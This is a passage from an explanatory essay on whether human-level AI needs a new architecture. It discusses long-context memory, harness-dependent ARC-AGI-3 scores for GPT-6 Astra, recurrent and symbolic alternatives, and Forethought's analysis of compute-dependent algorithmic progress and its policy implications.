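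Amodei thinks it probably doesn't matter that models need much more data than people to learn. In 2023 he said that if scaling continues, the useful question is how far models' abilities are from people's, and they didn't seem very far to him. His argument is strong for work with plenty of written examples, but weaker where experience is hard to get. The newsletter Transformer points out that a learner in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and still make odd mistakes.

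### Long memory

Patel noted in February 2026 that context lengths had grown from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly the same range for about two years. Users also reported that models got worse at using very long contexts. Amodei said this was "an engineering and inference problem", not a research problem. Developers have to train on longer texts and store the numbers that attention needs for every earlier token. A model trained on short texts may perform worse on long ones.

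He pointed out that a million tokens is already a lot, since a person would need days or weeks to read that much. Patel roughly estimated that six months on a job might take 10 million or 100 million tokens. For a model the size of Olmo Hybrid, one layer of full attention would need about 160 gigabytes of memory after 10 million tokens. Developers could build machines with enough memory or use a hybrid with fewer full-attention layers, so engineering and architecture are not really alternatives here. A new design would lower the price of a long memory, and at some length, whether anyone offers it depends on that price.

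Some apparent limits on memory have come mainly from the software around a model rather than from its architecture. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled when its researchers changed the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. Their version kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction, which condenses a long history to make room. In one game, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first with the official harness, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's. The games are short, however, so these results are not much evidence about how a model would handle six months of work.

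### Following a changing situation

State tracking is the strongest candidate for an architectural gap, because theorists have proved limits on it that hold if the conjecture about circuits discussed earlier is true. Anil makes the argument on practical grounds. Transformers usually have between a few dozen and a hundred layers, and he calls written reasoning a patch for that lack of depth that makes hard problems slow and expensive to solve.

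Whether human-level AI needs another architectural advance depends on how well models can make up for the limits of their layers by writing notes. People also write things down when a problem has too many steps to hold in their heads, and this isn't usually considered a failure of intelligence. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to do the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and developed its own shorthand. In one game, its notes recorded the current level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms. A system that keeps such notes doesn't have to carry the whole situation through its layers. A robot that has to react in a fraction of a second would have less time to write notes, so a design that updates its state internally could matter more there.

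### Astra and earlier predictions of limits

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, scored Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness lets any model carry forward notes it selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves OpenAI's internal reasoning data between requests and uses compaction.

| Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% |
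| GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the many reports that compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, since those scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain from one model to the next. The adapter added up to 37 points and cut the running cost from about $26,000 to about $19,000. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

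Models have passed other supposed limits too. In 2023 Amodei said that models were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems and made "really dumb mistakes". Three years later OpenAI credited Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. This record is a reason to be wary of claims that present systems will never do some particular thing. But optimists have also been wrong, as Tworek was in predicting AGI in 2025.

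Some people think artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived with Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said so three days after the release, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. If they are right, an architecture like Astra's is enough for human-level systems. ARC Prize does not treat Astra's result on its games as proof of AGI, because the games are bounded and deterministic and have fixed goals. Marcus estimates that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria for AGI he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

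In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls Astra a genuine advance and finds it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI model builds symbolic models of a world. He has a point, since he argued for years that AI would need such models. But he also argued that they would require a different kind of architecture, and Astra's notes don't show whether they did. A plain transformer might have learned to write useful symbols, or OpenAI might have changed the network, the training or the surrounding software to encourage this.

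Outsiders cannot tell whether human-level systems need another architectural advance, because the leading developers disclose little about their architectures. Such an advance may already be in use. Marcus complains that scientists don't know much about how Astra works. Huang says that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units, which suggests that compute played a large part but leaves the architecture unknown. Astra's scores are therefore good evidence against claims that no deployed system can do such tasks, but they don't show that an unchanged transformer can do them or that scaling alone was enough.

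### Measured results from other designs

Pathway, a company built around a different design, tested a small recurrent model on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of coloured-grid puzzles (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026, *BDH-CQ*). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of a rule, such as "mark the cells that are filled in both panels", and must apply it to a new grid.

BDH-CQ first reads the examples one at a time and updates a recurrent memory:

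*S<sub>t</sub>* = *U*(*S*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *D<sub>t</sub>*)

*D<sub>t</sub>* is an example, *S<sub>t</sub>* the memory after reading it, and *U* an update whose weights stay fixed. The model then encodes the new grid as a working state *H*<sub>0</sub> and revises that state a number of times before it produces an answer:

*H*<sub>*r*+1</sub> = *F*(*H<sub>r</sub>*, *S<sub>K</sub>*)

*S<sub>K</sub>* is the memory after the last example. The model can repeat the step to gain depth without writing the long chain of tokens that Anil objects to. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved 21, 27 and 29.5 percent of the 400 public puzzles at three increasing levels of repetition.

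The paper's main result is that BDH-CQ, a model with only 150 million weights, scored 29.5 percent at $0.0007 a puzzle. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, on a low setting, scored 34.2 percent at $0.04 a puzzle, or about $0.008 after a price cut. At the reduced price, Luna costs roughly 11 times as much as BDH-CQ. Later in the paper, however, a BDH-CQ run with the same score costs $0.00265 a puzzle, which would make Luna only about 3 times as expensive. Pathway also trained BDH-CQ specifically on ARC-style puzzles, while Luna is a general language model. The auditors described as independent are among the paper's co-authors, and Pathway keeps the exact update rules and training recipe secret.

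A better comparison is a small transformer with the same specialty. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 76 percent on the same public puzzles from a transformer with 75 million weights, half as many as BDH-CQ. Training it and generating all the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. At $3 an hour, the rate Pathway assumes for a similar chip, that is about 3 cents a puzzle including training, which Pathway's figure leaves out. The two systems may have trained under different rules, since Engdahl and colleagues kept the examples in the test puzzles out of training, whereas some other ARC systems train on them. Each company also reported its own result. Still, BDH-CQ's score alone gives no reason to think that the transformer architecture limits small models on these puzzles.

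Pathway's own follow-up tests are more informative about the design. The researchers froze the model and made new puzzles that varied one difficulty at a time. The model learned up to eight colour substitutions from examples and applied them correctly in all 96 tests. It did worse at sorting bars by height. After examples with two to four bars, it was almost perfect with five, but got 29 of 36 right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In another test with eight bars, it got none of 24 right after short examples and 13 when the researchers included one eight-bar example. So the repeated step did not give it a sorting procedure that works at any length, even though a recurrent design could in principle represent one.

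Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports the researchers' claim that such models signal a "post-transformer" era, but a score on small coloured grids can't support that. Engdahl and colleagues also say that early experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion weights show scaling laws like the transformer's. If so, the design might compete at large scale, but similar scaling laws wouldn't give it the kind of widening lead that the transformer had over the LSTM.

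At the other extreme, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program without neural networks. It searches for short sets of rules that reproduce a puzzle's examples. AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2 for $0.000035 each, on an ordinary processor. Cognizant's transformer scored about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with a neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the combined system scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. They present the result as a sign that each approach can solve puzzles the other misses, and they don't call for a return to purely symbolic AI. This is the best measured support here for Marcus's preference for mixed systems, although it comes from a narrow test and a self-published paper.

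### If large gains appear only at large compute

Altman hopes that AI will help find the next architecture. Some forecasters go further and describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms so fast that capabilities surge without more chips. Forethought asks what the LSTM's history implies for that scenario.

Using Gundlach's measurements, Forethought calculates that algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the amounts of compute that developers actually used. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, the gain would have been only 155 times, a doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Both figures depend on the long extrapolation from tiny LSTMs, so the contrast between them is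 more reliable than either number.

Other methods may follow the same pattern. Gundlach's team treated mixture-of-experts models as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that puts the gain at 7 times at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and another that puts it at 20 times at 10<sup>20</sup>. These estimates conflict, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because there is little to reward when a model almost never gets the right answer. Forethought admits that nobody has measured this properly. Selecting better training data, by contrast, may help small models more than large ones.

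If much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from running the same algorithms on more compute, that part of the progress would stop when compute stopped growing. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would then be less likely than the historical record suggests.

Small experiments would also be a poor guide for the automated researchers. Suppose a new design gives a hundredfold gain at the largest scale, and the gain shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold reduction in compute, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM does on Gundlach's curves. In a test with a thousandth of the compute, the design would look about 7 times better than the old one. With a millionth, it would look about half as good, and a researcher relying on tests of that size would reject it.

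Forethought also sees a case for the opposite conclusion. If each increase in compute makes a new set of improvements worth finding, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain. AI researchers with enough chips for runs of 10<sup>32</sup> operations might find many algorithms that are useless at 10<sup>27</sup>. An explosion that began after such a build-up could go much further than one that began today. Forethought doesn't choose between the two conclusions, and the evidence seems too weak to settle the question, because one large change of architecture is a very small sample for judging how many others remain.

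The consequences for policy are a little clearer. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It would also restrict research on algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the limit in five years would achieve what now takes about 240 times as much compute. If most large gains appear only in larger runs, the limit would stay effective for longer without restrictions on research, and governments would have less reason to impose them. Another proposal, AI 2040, would let the largest runs grow from 10<sup>26</sup> operations to 10<sup>32</sup> by 2035 while slowing the discovery of better algorithms. Forethought expects slowing discovery to be much harder under those conditions, because every increase in compute would make the next improvement as large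 as the transformer easier to notice, even in a clumsy first version.
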